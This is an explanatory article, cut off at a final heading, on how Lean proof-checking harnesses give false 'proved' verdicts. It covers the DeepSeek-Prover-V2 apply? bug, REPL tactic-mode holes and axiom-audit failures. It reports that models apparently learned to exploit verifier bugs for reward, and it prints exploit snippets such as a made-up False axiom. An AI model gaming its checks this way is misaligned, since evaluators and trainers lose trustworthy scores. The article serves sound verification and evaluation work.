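# Proof-checking harness bugs and theorem-statement substitution in neural theorem provers

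## What happens between a model's proof and the verdict "proved"?

Neural theorem provers are language models that write mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a program called a proof assistant can check every step. Much of the current work uses Lean, an open-source proof assistant with a large community library of mathematics called Mathlib. Unlike a proof in ordinary prose, a Lean proof does not need a human grader, so a laboratory can automatically score a model on thousands of problems and use the scores to train it.

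Lean's kernel, a small part of the system, checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. A model's proof reaches the kernel through ordinary software called the harness, which builds a file, runs Lean, reads the output and decides whether the attempt counts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five Lean benchmarks, treats the kernel as a trust boundary. The kernel guarantees that a given proof establishes a given formal statement, but everything before and after that check needs some other safeguard. A harness can therefore report "proved" for a theorem that nobody has proved, even when the kernel works correctly.

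### One theorem from prompt to verdict

The Chinese company DeepSeek illustrates the use of its DeepSeek-Prover-V2 models with an easy problem from the miniF2F benchmark: show that the positive difference between 120% of 30 and 130% of 20 is 10. In Lean it looks like this:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_10 : abs ((120 : ℝ) / 100 * 30 - 130 / 100 * 20) = 10 := by
  sorry
```

The statement runs from the first colon after the name to the `:=`, and the proof comes after that. Here the proof is just `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A few lines above the theorem load Mathlib and set up notation. They are also part of the question because they determine what the symbols mean. The theorem and these lines together are the posed statement.

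DeepSeek's prompt template contains all of this text and instructs the model to write a proof plan and then complete the code. The Lean text that comes back is the submission. A correct one can be very short, with this line in place of `sorry`:

```lean
  rw [abs_of_nonneg] <;> norm_num
```

`rw` and `norm_num` are tactics, commands that build part of a proof automatically. Here, `rw` applies the library lemma that |a| = a whenever a is not negative. `norm_num` calculates that 36 − 26 = 10 and confirms that this difference is not negative.

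The harness then assembles a file, either by pasting the model's tactics under the harness's own copy of the theorem or by taking the model's whole file. A model that completes the code as instructed will normally repeat the theorem before proving it, so a harness that takes the whole file depends on the model having copied the theorem faithfully.

Lean processes the file one command at a time. Its elaborator turns human-readable text into full formal terms, filling in whatever the writer left out. In the example, only 120 is marked as a real number (ℝ), and the elaborator infers that the other numbers are real too and selects division on the reals. Tactics run during elaboration and produce a proof term, which is the whole argument written in the kernel's language. Elaboration also matters for security. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, commands can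 run arbitrary code at this stage, and each command can change the syntax and state in which Lean processes the next.

The elaborator then sends the kernel a declaration, which here consists of a name, a statement and a proof term. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing your own checker, describes the central test. The kernel computes which statement the proof term proves, and it accepts the theorem only if that statement agrees, after unfolding definitions and computing, with the one in the declaration. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because if a faulty tactic produces a bad proof term, the kernel rejects it. However, the kernel does not receive the prompt, so it cannot check whether the declaration's statement matches the one the model was asked to prove.

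After the kernel accepts a declaration, Lean adds it to the environment, its record of every definition and theorem accepted so far. Lean keeps errors, warnings and notes in a separate message log, and a theorem can enter the environment even when Lean has logged an error for it. When a tactic fails, for instance, Lean logs an error but can also fill in the missing part of the proof with an axiom, `sorryAx`, and record the theorem anyway. An entry in the environment is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a theorem was proved.

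Loading Mathlib afresh for every attempt would be slow, so many harnesses use a REPL ("read-eval-print loop"), a long-running process that takes Lean code from another program and returns messages. According to the documentation of Lean's REPL, the reply to a command has three parts: a number that identifies the resulting environment, any messages, and a list of the places where `sorry` occurs. For the correct proof above, the reply is little more than `{"env": 0}`. It has no field to indicate that a particular theorem was proved, so the harness has to infer success from the absence of reported problems and decide which problems count. If the model had left `sorry` in place, the reply would have contained the message "declaration uses 'sorry'", which Lean classifies as a warning, not an error.

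Harnesses handle the reply in different ways. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, used the Kimina Lean Server, which runs a pool of REPL processes in parallel. They counted an attempt as successful if it compiled and the server detected no `sorry`. Time limits can also affect the verdict. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the harness counted any attempt that took longer than 15 seconds as a failure, even if the proof was correct.

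### What the verdict is used for

Reinforcement learning turns the verdict into a training signal. The model writes many attempts, the harness scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make text like the better-scoring attempts more probable. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave each proof a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. In each round, they sampled 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and compared the proofs of the same problem with one another, using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

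The arithmetic of that comparison shows why a loophole tends to stick once a model has stumbled on it. In its usual form, GRPO gives attempt *i*, with reward *rᵢ*, the weight

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If all 32 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the theorem contributes nothing. If exactly one passes, its weight is √31, about 5.6, while each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18. The formula does not take into account why the attempt passed. If the model cannot prove a theorem, one accidental false pass therefore supplies the entire training signal for that theorem. The model then produces more text like it in later samples, which also earn rewards.

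Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers under reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases reward. This prediction is a little too strong, because training cannot reinforce an exploit that never appears in a sample. But 256 problems with 32 attempts each make 8,192 samples a round, so even rare exploits have many chances to appear. Ren and colleagues also used expert iteration, which adds successful proofs to the next model's training examples, including any proofs that were wrongly accepted.

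The same verdicts determine benchmark scores, and two benchmarks recur throughout this literature. *MiniF2F* (2021) introduced formal statements of 488 Olympiad-level problems for several proof systems, drawing on sources such as the American AIME contest and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The test set contains 244 of these problems.

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark of 640 hand-formalized theorems from the Putnam competition, the leading undergraduate mathematics contest in North America. It has grown slightly since, and later papers report results out of 658 or 659 problems.

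A prover usually gets many attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if one attempt is accepted. Ren and colleagues reported 88.9% on the miniF2F test set for their largest model with 8,192 attempts per problem. A score like that can involve up to two million verdicts, and one false "proved" on a problem that no attempt actually solved raises it by 0.4 percentage points.

### What a sound verdict needs

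A verdict of "proved" is correct only if the environment contains the posed theorem, its recorded statement is the one that was posed, and its proof relies only on allowed axioms. Some recent evaluations come close to this standard. *MerLean-Prover* (2026), for example, counts a problem as solved only if the Lean code builds cleanly, keeps the original theorem's signature and passes an audit of its axioms.

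A harness that looks only for error messages establishes none of this, as a few changes to `mathd_algebra_10` make plain.

Suppose the submission puts the whole theorem inside comment marks. Lean loads Mathlib, skips the comment and reports no errors because there is nothing to check, but the environment contains no `mathd_algebra_10`. A search for the name would catch this. The same thing can happen less obviously, as when a Lean bug gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 credit for theorems that Lean never recorded. The REPL also has an experimental mode in which a program applies tactics one by one until no goals remain, but its documentation warns that users cannot yet do anything with the completed proof state. So an empty goal list doesn't mean that the theorem is in the environment. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes the prover of the same name, deals with this by writing each finished proof to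 a self-contained file and running Lean on it again.

Changing only one character of the theorem, ℝ to ℤ, makes the numbers integers. Integer division in Lean discards the remainder, so 120/100 and 130/100 both become 1. The left-hand side becomes |30 − 20|, which also happens to be 10. The same two tactics prove the theorem, the kernel accepts it, and the environment gains a theorem with the expected name. This theorem is true, but it is about rounded division and is not the problem that was posed.

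A harness that counts errors but ignores warnings will accept a proof containing `sorry`, because Lean reports `sorry` only as a warning. A harness that also rejects warnings, or searches the text for `sorry`, can still accept a proof that relies on a made-up axiom. Lean lets users declare any axiom, so a model can write `axiom shortcut : False` above the theorem and then prove the theorem with `exact shortcut.elim`, because anything follows from a contradiction. The resulting file has no errors, no warnings and no `sorry`.

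These harness failures differ from two other problems that can also make a score wrong. A kernel error would let Lean's trusted core accept a proof term that does not prove the declared statement. With a badly translated problem, Lean and the harness work correctly and the model proves the formal statement it was given, but that statement does not express the intended mathematics. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the miniF2F problems.

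### Two basic tools

The standard way to check axioms is the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name. It lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard and harmless ones: `propext` (equivalent propositions are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (related elements become equal in a quotient). If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of one it uses is unfinished. Any unfamiliar name, such as `shortcut`, needs an explanation. An axiom audit runs this command and rejects any theorem that depends on an axiom outside the allowed set. It also catches the commented-out theorem, because Lean returns an error when the name does not exist.

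The audit reads declarations from the environment but does not recheck their proofs. Limperg (2023) demonstrated the consequence in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a post on the Lean community's chat forum. A few lines of code added `falso`, a supposed proof of `False`, to the environment without sending it to the kernel. When another user proved `False` from it and ran `#print axioms` on the result, Lean reported that the theorem did not depend on any axioms.

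Within a day a Lean developer had posted a prototype that sent every declaration through the kernel again. The kernel rejected `falso` at once, since the supposed proof did not have the type `False`. A tool called lean4checker does this job. When Lean compiles a file, it saves the resulting declarations in an `.olean` file, and lean4checker loads them and replays them through the kernel. It uses Lean's own kernel, so an error in the kernel would affect both runs. According to Lean's deprecation notice for lean4checker, the tool has shipped with Lean since version 4.28.0 under the name leanchecker.

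How much checking is enough depends on where the proof came from. According to the Lean Language Reference, a build without errors or warnings is sufficient for everyday work by honest users. The reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", its term for code meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Neither the axiom audit nor the replay tests the condition that the recorded statement matches the posed one, so the integer version of `mathd_algebra_10` passes both.

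## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V2 get credit for theorems that Lean never recorded?

On 30 April 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in 7-billion and 671-billion-parameter versions. Ren and colleagues reported that the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench. The other provers in their comparison solved 7 or 8.

Both models can write Lean code directly or write a proof plan first. Their paper also reported the surprising result that, without a plan, the 7B model solved 23 PutnamBench problems with 1,024 attempts at each, while the 671B model solved only 16 in the same mode. The larger model had not solved 13 of the 23, so Ren and colleagues added those to its 49 for a combined total of 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they linked the 7B model's success to a habit of using `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, Mathlib tools for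 working with the sizes of sets. Neither of the two examples printed in an appendix was a proof.

### The proofs in the appendix

One of the examples, `putnam_2005_a4`, concerns an *n* × *n* matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually orthogonal. If the matrix contains an *a* × *b* block made up entirely of 1s, show that *ab* ≤ *n*. In outline, the model's argument is this chain:

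```lean
a * b = Cardinal.toNat (a * b)   -- simp
    _ ≤ Cardinal.toNat n         -- apply?
    _ = n                        -- simp
```

`Cardinal.toNat` converts a cardinal (the size of a possibly infinite set) into a natural number. *ab* and *n* are already natural numbers, so turning them into cardinals and back changes nothing, and the top and bottom lines are trivial. The middle line restates the original problem in different notation, and its only justification is `apply?`. The proof never uses the fact that the rows are orthogonal.

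`apply?` helps people who are writing a proof by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and printing suggestions. If no lemma finishes the goal, `apply?` fills the gap with a `sorry` so the user can continue with the rest of the file. *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search in Lean, therefore treats a leftover `apply?` as equivalent to `sorry` and bans the tactic by default.

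The day after the release, Wang Jingting pointed out on the Lean community's chat forum that both appendix proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove only trivial facts. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, asked whether the PutnamBench problem was wrong or DeepSeek's harness had a bug. He worried that DeepSeek's scores might be much too high if the harness was at fault.

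The early re-checks disagreed. Marco Dos Santos ran the matrix proof through the Kimina Lean Server, which accepted it only if `sorry` was allowed. Auguste Poiroux ran all of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and found nothing wrong. Pietro Monticone then noticed an `apply?` in one of them, `algebra_amgm_prod1toneq1_sum1tongeqn`, a special case of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. Poiroux's run had missed it because Lean 4.9.0, unlike newer versions, did not warn about the resulting `sorry`.

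For most of that day people suspected the REPL. `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions, and one theory was that these had pushed the warning past a message limit. Then Thomas Zhu put DeepSeek's proofs into a fresh Lean 4.9.0 project and built them without the REPL. The warning was still missing, so the fault had to be in Lean.

### A proof of `False` in four lines

On 2 May Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, posted a minimal example:

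```lean
import Mathlib.Tactic.TypeStar
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

`False` has no proof, so Lean should reject this file, but Lean 4.9.0 processed it without any error or warning. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, soon reproduced the behavior without Mathlib by writing `Type _` instead of `Type*`.

Lean arranges types in levels called universes, which prevents paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. A theorem can leave a level open as a parameter, but the parameter must appear in the theorem's statement unless the author declares it explicitly. The line `have := Type*` mentions a universe without specifying its level, and nothing else in the theorem determines it. Lean therefore creates a parameter, `u_1`, that occurs only inside the proof, which is an error.

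Lean also inserts a special kind of `sorry`, called a synthetic `sorry`, in place of code it could not process. By convention, it logs an error first. Lean then hides any later error message that contains a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that the problem already reported caused it. Otherwise, a single typing mistake would give users many secondary errors.

Zhu traced the example through the source code of Lean 4.9.0:

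1. `apply?` finds no lemma that proves `False`. It fills the goal with a synthetic `sorry` but doesn't log an error, which breaks the convention.
2. Lean checks the theorem for universe levels that occur only in the proof, finds `u_1` and raises an error.
3. The error message contains the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides it.
4. The error still stops elaboration. Lean therefore never reaches the step that would submit the theorem to the kernel and log the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'".

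The output contains only the suggestions from `apply?`, and the environment does not contain `f`.

The exploit needs both the search tactic `apply?` and the stray universe level. On Lean 4.9.0, `example : False := by apply?`, which has no stray level, gives the usual warning about `sorry`. The stray level with an ordinary `sorry` gives the universe error. Zhu confirmed the explanation by replacing `apply?` with a hand-inserted synthetic `sorry`, and Lean again gave no error or warning. When he changed the flag that marks the `sorry` as synthetic, the universe error appeared.

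`Cardinal.toNat` triggers the same sequence because Mathlib has a separate type of cardinals at every universe level. When the matrix proof turns *ab* into a cardinal, nothing determines the level, since every level gives the same natural number. Lean again adds a universe parameter that the statement doesn't contain. A forum user, RexWang, used this to construct a "proof" that any natural number is less than or equal to any other. In the miniF2F proof, the extra level came from `Type*`.

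The evidence is weaker for the other appendix proof, `putnam_2007_b4`, which is about counting pairs of polynomials. It also combines cardinals with `apply?`, but the printed version does not compile. Monticone found an error just before the `apply?`. Zhu saw a clear problem with the indentation and suggested that DeepSeek might have damaged the code when copying it into the paper.

### What each check returned

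The table gives results for Zhu's example or Morrison's version of it, except in the `#print axioms` row, which comes from a test of the miniF2F theorem.

| Check | Lean version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code editor | 4.9.0 | No errors or warnings |
| `lake build --wfail`, a build that treats warnings as failures | 4.9.0 | Success |
| lean4checker | 4.9.0 | Success |
| Using `f` to prove another theorem | 4.9.0 | Error: unknown identifier |
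| `#print axioms` | 4.9.0 | Error: unknown constant |
| Autograder | 4.9.0 | "Declaration not found in submission" |
| Autograder | 4.15.0 | "Proof contains sorry" |

DeepSeek used the kind of check that fails here. Huajian Xin, a co-author who left before his colleagues finished the project, said that the harness for the previous model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, relied on Lean's warning messages. He expected V2 to use the same mechanism, and according to the paper, both models used the same testing environment. Such a harness returns "proved" when there is no message to count against the proof.

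lean4checker succeeded because it replays only saved declarations, and `f` was not among them. Rute's *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (2025) calls extracting the proofs and running lean4checker the gold standard in general, but acknowledges that this would not have caught the bug.

`#print axioms` does expose the missing theorem, but only as it would expose a commented-out one, by failing to print a list of axioms. `sorryAx` never appears in the output, so a script that rejects only output containing that word would pass the missing theorem. Rute's definition of a pass avoids this by requiring the command to print a list of axioms that contains nothing beyond the three standard ones.

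Rob Lewis wrote the autograder to mark students' Lean homework against a reference file. The DeepSeek case required no new checking logic. Lewis only had to adapt an older version to a different folder layout so that it would run on Lean 4.9.0. The autograder's two messages differ because Lean 4.15.0, unlike 4.9.0, records the theorem, with the `sorry` visible in its proof.

### When Lean fixed the bug

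DeepSeek used a version of Lean from July 2024, and Lean 4.13.0 had already removed the form of the bug that its models used. Zhu traced the fix to change 5402 in Lean's repository, which moved the universe check later and let elaboration continue after the error, so Lean now records `f` and issues the warning about `sorry`. No one in the forum discussion found an earlier report of the bug, so the Lean developers may have removed it without knowing that anyone could exploit it.

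The underlying fault in `apply?` had survived, however. On 3 May Zhu found a variant that worked on the current release:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

The keyword `partial` lets a programmer define a recursive function without proving that it terminates. Here `g` is not a function, so Lean should have rejected the definition and also warned about the `sorry`, but it did neither. Zhu reported the variant, and two days later Morrison announced that a fix would arrive in the third release candidate of version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues date the whole bug to versions before 4.20.0. That is correct for the `partial` variant, but ordinary theorems were unaffected from 4.13.0 on.

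One forum user objected that DeepSeek was still using Lean 4.9.0 after everyone else had moved on. Poiroux thought DeepSeek had probably built its tools and datasets around that version. Upgrading would also have broken some proofs. When RexWang ran the published miniF2F proofs on Lean 4.19.0, 73 of them failed, mostly because library theorems had been renamed. A model trained on the old names would lose points for proofs that were correct in the version it learned from. Looking up the theorem after each run would have caught the problem on the old version with much less disruption.

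### The separate fault in `#print axioms`

While people were investigating the miniF2F proof, Zhu ran `#print axioms` on it in a recent version of Lean and got a clean result for a theorem that plainly depended on `sorry`. This turned out to be a different bug. A short example shows it:

```lean
universe u
theorem f : False := by
  let a {α : Type u} : α → α := id
  sorry
#print axioms f
```

In forum users' tests, Lean 4.18.0 correctly listed `sorryAx`, but a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0 reported that `f` did not depend on any axioms.

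Zhu traced this to asynchronous elaboration, in which Lean works on several parts of a file in parallel. Lean keeps one record of the theorems available to the elaborator and another of those the kernel has accepted. After the universe error, `f` was in the elaborator's record but not in the kernel's. `#print axioms` found the name in the elaborator's record, so it didn't return an "unknown constant" error. It then searched the kernel's record for the theorem's dependencies, found no `f`, and returned an empty list. The autograder uses the same function to collect axioms.

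This fault is nearly the reverse of the `apply?` bug. On 4.9.0, the build succeeds and the axiom command returns an error. On 4.19.0, the axiom command gives a clean result, but Lean logs an error and a warning during the build. Zhu therefore suggested running both checks, but conceded that this was ad hoc and that a future prover might find a bug that defeats both.

The two bugs were easy to confuse because both involve a stray universe level. Rute at first announced that an AI had found a way past `#print axioms`, but later withdrew the claim and apologized for being too sensational. The Lean 4.19 bug could not have affected DeepSeek's training, which used Lean 4.9.0, and as far as anyone in the discussion knew, DeepSeek's harness did not run `#print axioms`.

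### What happened to the scores

DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test set and 222 for the validation set. Several volunteers re-checked all of them. RexWang and another user ran `#print axioms`, and the pseudonymous developer GasStationManager adapted SafeVerify, a checker based on lean4checker, to run on Lean 4.9.0. The only false proof was the one containing `apply?`. Checking another theorem, `mathd_numbertheory_221`, exhausted the memory on some laptops, but the theorem passed on a larger machine.

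The false proof was for a validation problem, so the validation count fell by one and the headline test-set score of 88.9% did not change.

The PutnamBench proofs took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, who relayed the forum's suspicion that these proofs were "nonsense" with a hidden `sorry`. By 5 May DeepSeek had sent them to George Tsoukalas, the lead author of PutnamBench. On 3 June he reported that all 49 had passed SafeVerify. The suspicion was therefore wrong about DeepSeek's most important result, though it was right about the proofs in the appendix.

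Tsoukalas did lower the count, but for a reason unrelated to the `apply?` bug. While reading the proofs, he found that two of the 49 problems had small mistakes in their formal statements that made them much easier than the originals. He sent DeepSeek the corrected versions, and the count fell from the 49 reported in the first edition of the paper to 47 of 657. The two false proofs that used the bug came from the 7B model and were never part of the 49.

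They do undermine the combined total of 62. DeepSeek published a revised paper around July 2025. According to forum users who summarized the changes in early August, it acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek also removed the false miniF2F proof from its published files and lowered the corresponding entry in its results table from 18 out of 18 to 17.

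"Several" doesn't specify how many of the 7B model's 13 extra solutions were valid. All 13 may have been invalid, but that is only a guess based on the scores. If so, the model solved 10 problems without a plan instead of 23, close to the 11 it solved when it did write a plan, and the anomaly that Ren and colleagues set out to explain would disappear. Vamshi and Yang re-audited the model in 2026 and flagged another `apply?` proof, for `putnam_1997_b5`.

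### Did the model learn the trick?

The 7B model made 1,024 attempts at each of about 650 problems in each mode. With more than 660,000 attempts per mode, some false passes could occur by accident, so finding a few among the accepted proofs doesn't show that training taught the model to produce them.

How often the pattern appeared is better evidence. Ren and colleagues wrote that the 7B model frequently used the cardinal functions, which they noticed before they knew about the bug. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind after working out what `Cardinal.toNat` did, since the model had introduced it "completely out of the blue". His reasoning is convincing for the matrix problem, where cardinals serve no mathematical purpose, but less so for the polynomial problem, which asks for the size of a set. Xin added that he had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the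 previous model.

The benchmark results support this. Without a plan, the 7B model beat the 671B model only on PutnamBench, which supplied both of the false proofs in the appendix. It trailed on miniF2F (75.0% to 78.3%), on the textbook problems of ProofNet (24.7% to 31.2%) and on DeepSeek's own ProverBench (49.5% to 52.3%). *LeanTree* also suggests that the smaller model may have done better on PutnamBench because it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

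Rute asked why, if the model had learned a trick that can "prove" anything, it didn't use the trick everywhere. Only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs contained `apply?`. Leni Aniva, another forum user, replied that DeepSeek had probably not trained the model for long enough for the habit to take over. Another possible reason is that `apply?` on its own produces a warning, so a model gets the reward only when it also happens to introduce a stray universe level. This is likely in problems about sizes of sets, but not in most miniF2F problems.

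It is less clear which part of the training caused the PutnamBench anomaly. DeepSeek's paper credits reinforcement learning, but it describes that stage as improving the mode in which the model writes a plan. The anomaly appeared in the other mode, which was trained with expert iteration.

GasStationManager suspected that the 671B model had written the false miniF2F proof, because the proof appeared in a table of that model's results. That would be hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's statement that the behavior was absent from the 671B model's outputs. However, the first edition of the paper says that DeepSeek collected the validation results during training, and it credits 220 of the 244 problems (90.2%) to a pipeline in which a general-purpose model split each problem into steps and a 7B prover solved the steps. The 671B model then added two more, both from the AIME contest. The false proof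 was not one of those two, so it was among the 220, and the 7B prover may well have written the faulty step. If DeepSeek followed its usual procedure, the false proof then became a training example.

Training probably reinforced the 7B model's use of `apply?`, but the published evidence can't show whether this happened through expert iteration, the later reinforcement learning or both. The 671B model also trained on proofs from expert iteration, and by DeepSeek's account it did not pick up the habit. A count of the accepted proofs containing `apply?` in each round of training could settle the matter, but the first version of the paper doesn't give one.

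### A bug in Lean or in the pipeline?

Morrison classified the fault as a user interface bug. Morrison agreed that it was bad for Lean to drop an error message, but no one could use the supposed proof of `False` to prove anything else, so it was not a soundness bug, meaning one that lets the kernel accept a false theorem. On this view, an AI laboratory must itself confirm that the theorem it claims is in the environment. Morrison compared the case to a file that redefines the word `theorem` to do nothing. Such a file also produces no errors, but nobody would say it proved anything.

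Patrick Massot, a mathematician and longtime Lean contributor, agreed that the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which never checked that the kernel had accepted the proof. He described `#print axioms` as a convenience command and objected when Rute presented its failure as a serious flaw in Lean.

Rute thought that this put too little blame on Lean. He estimated that 99% of users never run an external checker, and said that if Lean doesn't provide a robust and easy way to grade proofs automatically, people will do without one. He also asked what DeepSeek should have run on Lean 4.9.0. He had assumed lean4checker, but it turned out to accept the bad theorem. Zhu added that the comparison with a redefined `theorem` command was fair at the kernel level but didn't reflect how ordinary these proofs looked. They contained only standard tactics and passed the automatic build tests that Lean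 projects rely on.

Both sides are right about the facts, but they are partly answering different questions. Lean was at fault for reporting no error, and users shouldn't have to expect that from a standard tactic. But DeepSeek's harness treated the absence of errors as proof, which would have been a mistake even if `apply?` had worked perfectly, because a theorem inside a comment produces no errors either. Morrison's rule catches both cases and takes one extra command, so the pipeline was more responsible for the false scores than Lean was. Rute's complaint about the tools is still strong, because in May 2025 a laboratory could have run a strict build and lean4checker, two of the checks experts recommended, and still counted these theorems as proved.

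Participants also discussed whether `apply?` should fill a goal with `sorry` at all. Zhu argued that it shouldn't when it has found nothing that closes the goal, and that this change would help human users as well as language models. Eric Wieser, another Lean contributor, defended the existing behavior because it spares people an "unsolved goals" error on the goal they are working on. Massot did not want Lean to become less pleasant for humans for the sake of AI agents, though he was open to a separate setting for the agents.

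## How else can a failed check be read as a success?

DeepSeek's harness gave false credit because Lean 4.9.0 reported nothing about theorems it had not recorded. A harness can also give false credit on any version of Lean if it misreads Lean's reply or receives none. The likely mistakes depend on how the prover connects to Lean.

### Whole files and single steps

Lean's REPL has two modes. In command mode, a program sends complete declarations or a whole file. Lean processes the text much as it would in an editor and sends each finished proof to the kernel. In tactic mode, the program first sends a theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and the reply includes a number for the unfinished proof state. The program then sends one tactic at a time and gets back the goals that remain:

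```
{"cmd": "example : 1 = 1 := by sorry"}
{"tactic": "rfl", "proofState": 0}
```

Models that write whole proofs need only command mode. Tactic mode suits tree search, in which a program tries several tactics on the same goal and builds on the ones that work.

Many provers reach the REPL through another layer of software. LeanInteract is a Python library that wraps the REPL. The Kimina Lean Server manages many REPL processes in parallel and keeps loaded imports in memory for later requests (Project Numina and the Kimi Team, 2025, *Kimina Lean Server*). The team used it to train its own model, Kimina-Prover, according to a forum announcement also titled *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, 2025). *Pantograph* (2024) describes an alternative to the REPL, written entirely in Lean, that gives programs direct control over individual goals.

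Speed is a major reason for this extra software. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) timed the Kimina server on 10,000 proofs, which took an average of 0.164 seconds each. It also cites a figure of 640 CPU cores for checking proofs during Kimina-Prover Preview's training. Nobody reads individual replies at that volume, so it matters a lot which fields the training script reads.

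The Kimina server's reply for DeepSeek's matrix proof, which Dos Santos posted in the forum discussion of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, shows how much:

```
{'has_error': False, 'is_valid_no_sorry': False, 'is_valid_with_sorry': True}
```

A script that checks only `has_error` rewards this proof, while one that checks `is_valid_no_sorry` rejects it. Separate fields make the choice visible to whoever writes the script. However, the server builds on the REPL and can only sort what Lean reports. If Lean drops the warning, as version 4.9.0 did, the `sorry` field stays empty.

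### Searching for the word `sorry`

The simplest test for an unfinished proof is to search the submission for the word `sorry`. This search misses the placeholder when a tactic inserts it, because the word never appears in the model's text. Vamshi and Yang found proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B that compiled and passed the usual search for `sorry` but depended on `sorryAx`. A text search can also reject a correct proof because a comment contains the word.

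Searching Lean's output for the warning "declaration uses 'sorry'" is better because it catches placeholders that tactics insert, but it works only if Lean issues the warning and nobody changes its wording.

It also matters which declaration contains the placeholder. Eric Wieser posted this example in the DeepSeek discussion:

```lean
theorem foo : 1 = 0 := by
  let rec bar : 1 = 0 := by apply?
  exact bar
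```

`let rec` makes `bar` a separate declaration. The `sorry` placeholder is in `bar`, and the proof of `foo` refers to `bar`, so a program that inspects only the proof term of `foo` misses the placeholder. An axiom audit finds it by following the reference from `foo` to `bar`.

Wieser asked whether Pantograph would catch this. Leni Aniva, who works on Pantograph, replied that it would if the model worked through Pantograph's tactic interface, and posted an equivalent example in which `apply?` failed as soon as it ran. Pantograph rejects any tactic that produces a `sorry` and checks again at the end of the proof. But Aniva warned against giving unfiltered model output to `frontend.process`, the function that handles whole files, because the model could add axioms there.

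### Tactics that fail without an exception

A tactic can report failure by throwing an exception, which forces the calling program to handle it. It can also write to the message log and return normally, in which case the program may never detect the failure. Aniva argued that tactics should always throw exceptions.

The example was `ring_nf`, which rewrites algebraic expressions in a standard form. Aniva said that when `ring_nf` can't make progress, it just leaves a message and returns, and linked to a bug report about this (issue 97 in the tracker for Pantograph's Python interface). Another forum user, Aaron Liu, thought most tactics already threw exceptions. He couldn't reproduce the problem at first, but after seeing the report he agreed that `ring_nf` did not throw one.

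This bug does little harm to a verdict because the goal stays open, so a search wastes a step but does not gain a false proof. It would be worse if a tactic logged a failure and also closed the goal with a placeholder. A harness that checked only whether the list of remaining goals was empty would then count the theorem as proved. Tactic mode turned out to have several ways of emptying that list without a proof.

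### Three proofs that 1 = 0

In April 2025 Morrison (2025), in *request for help on the REPL*, invited users to discuss the REPL's known problems. Matěj Kripner, who was building a prover that used tactic mode, replied with three "proofs" that it accepted. The first takes three steps:

```lean
cases 1
rfl
apply ?succ
```

`cases 1` splits the goal into a case for zero and a case for positive numbers, called `succ`. `rfl` proves the zero case, and `apply ?succ` then uses the remaining goal as its own proof.

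The second takes a number *n* that is not equal to 2. A proof that *n* = 2 would give a contradiction, but that proof is left as `_`, a blank that Lean is supposed to fill in but can't.

The third is a theorem named `self_application` whose whole proof is `rw [self_application]`, so the proof uses the theorem it is meant to prove. This works because the program had to send the theorem with a `sorry` to start tactic mode, which put the theorem in the environment before the tactic ran.

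Lean reports errors for such proofs in command mode. Morrison explained that the REPL never sent tactic-mode proofs to the kernel. The kernel accepts only complete proofs, and a proof in progress still contains metavariables, which are holes for later tactics to fill. The REPL did not send the proof to the kernel even after the last goal was gone.

A type check outside the kernel can miss errors that the kernel would catch. In *type_check*, Han (2021) found a malformed proof of 0 = 1 that passed the type check available to tactics in Lean 3, the previous version of Lean. When he wrote the proof out as an ordinary example, the kernel rejected it.

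Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that their prover exploited the gap in tactic mode, finding 12 incorrect proofs for problems in the miniF2F validation set that the REPL accepted. One was for `mathd_algebra_422`, which asks for the value of *x* at which σ(*x* + 1) = σ⁻¹(*x*), where σ(*x*) = 5*x* − 12. The stated answer, 47/24, is correct, so someone checking only the mathematics would see nothing wrong. But the proof leaves a blank unfilled, and Lean rejects it outside tactic mode with the error "don't know how to synthesize placeholder".

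Tree search is well suited to finding such holes, even with a model that has never been rewarded for using one, because it tries many tactics at every goal and keeps those that appear to work.

### Repairing tactic mode

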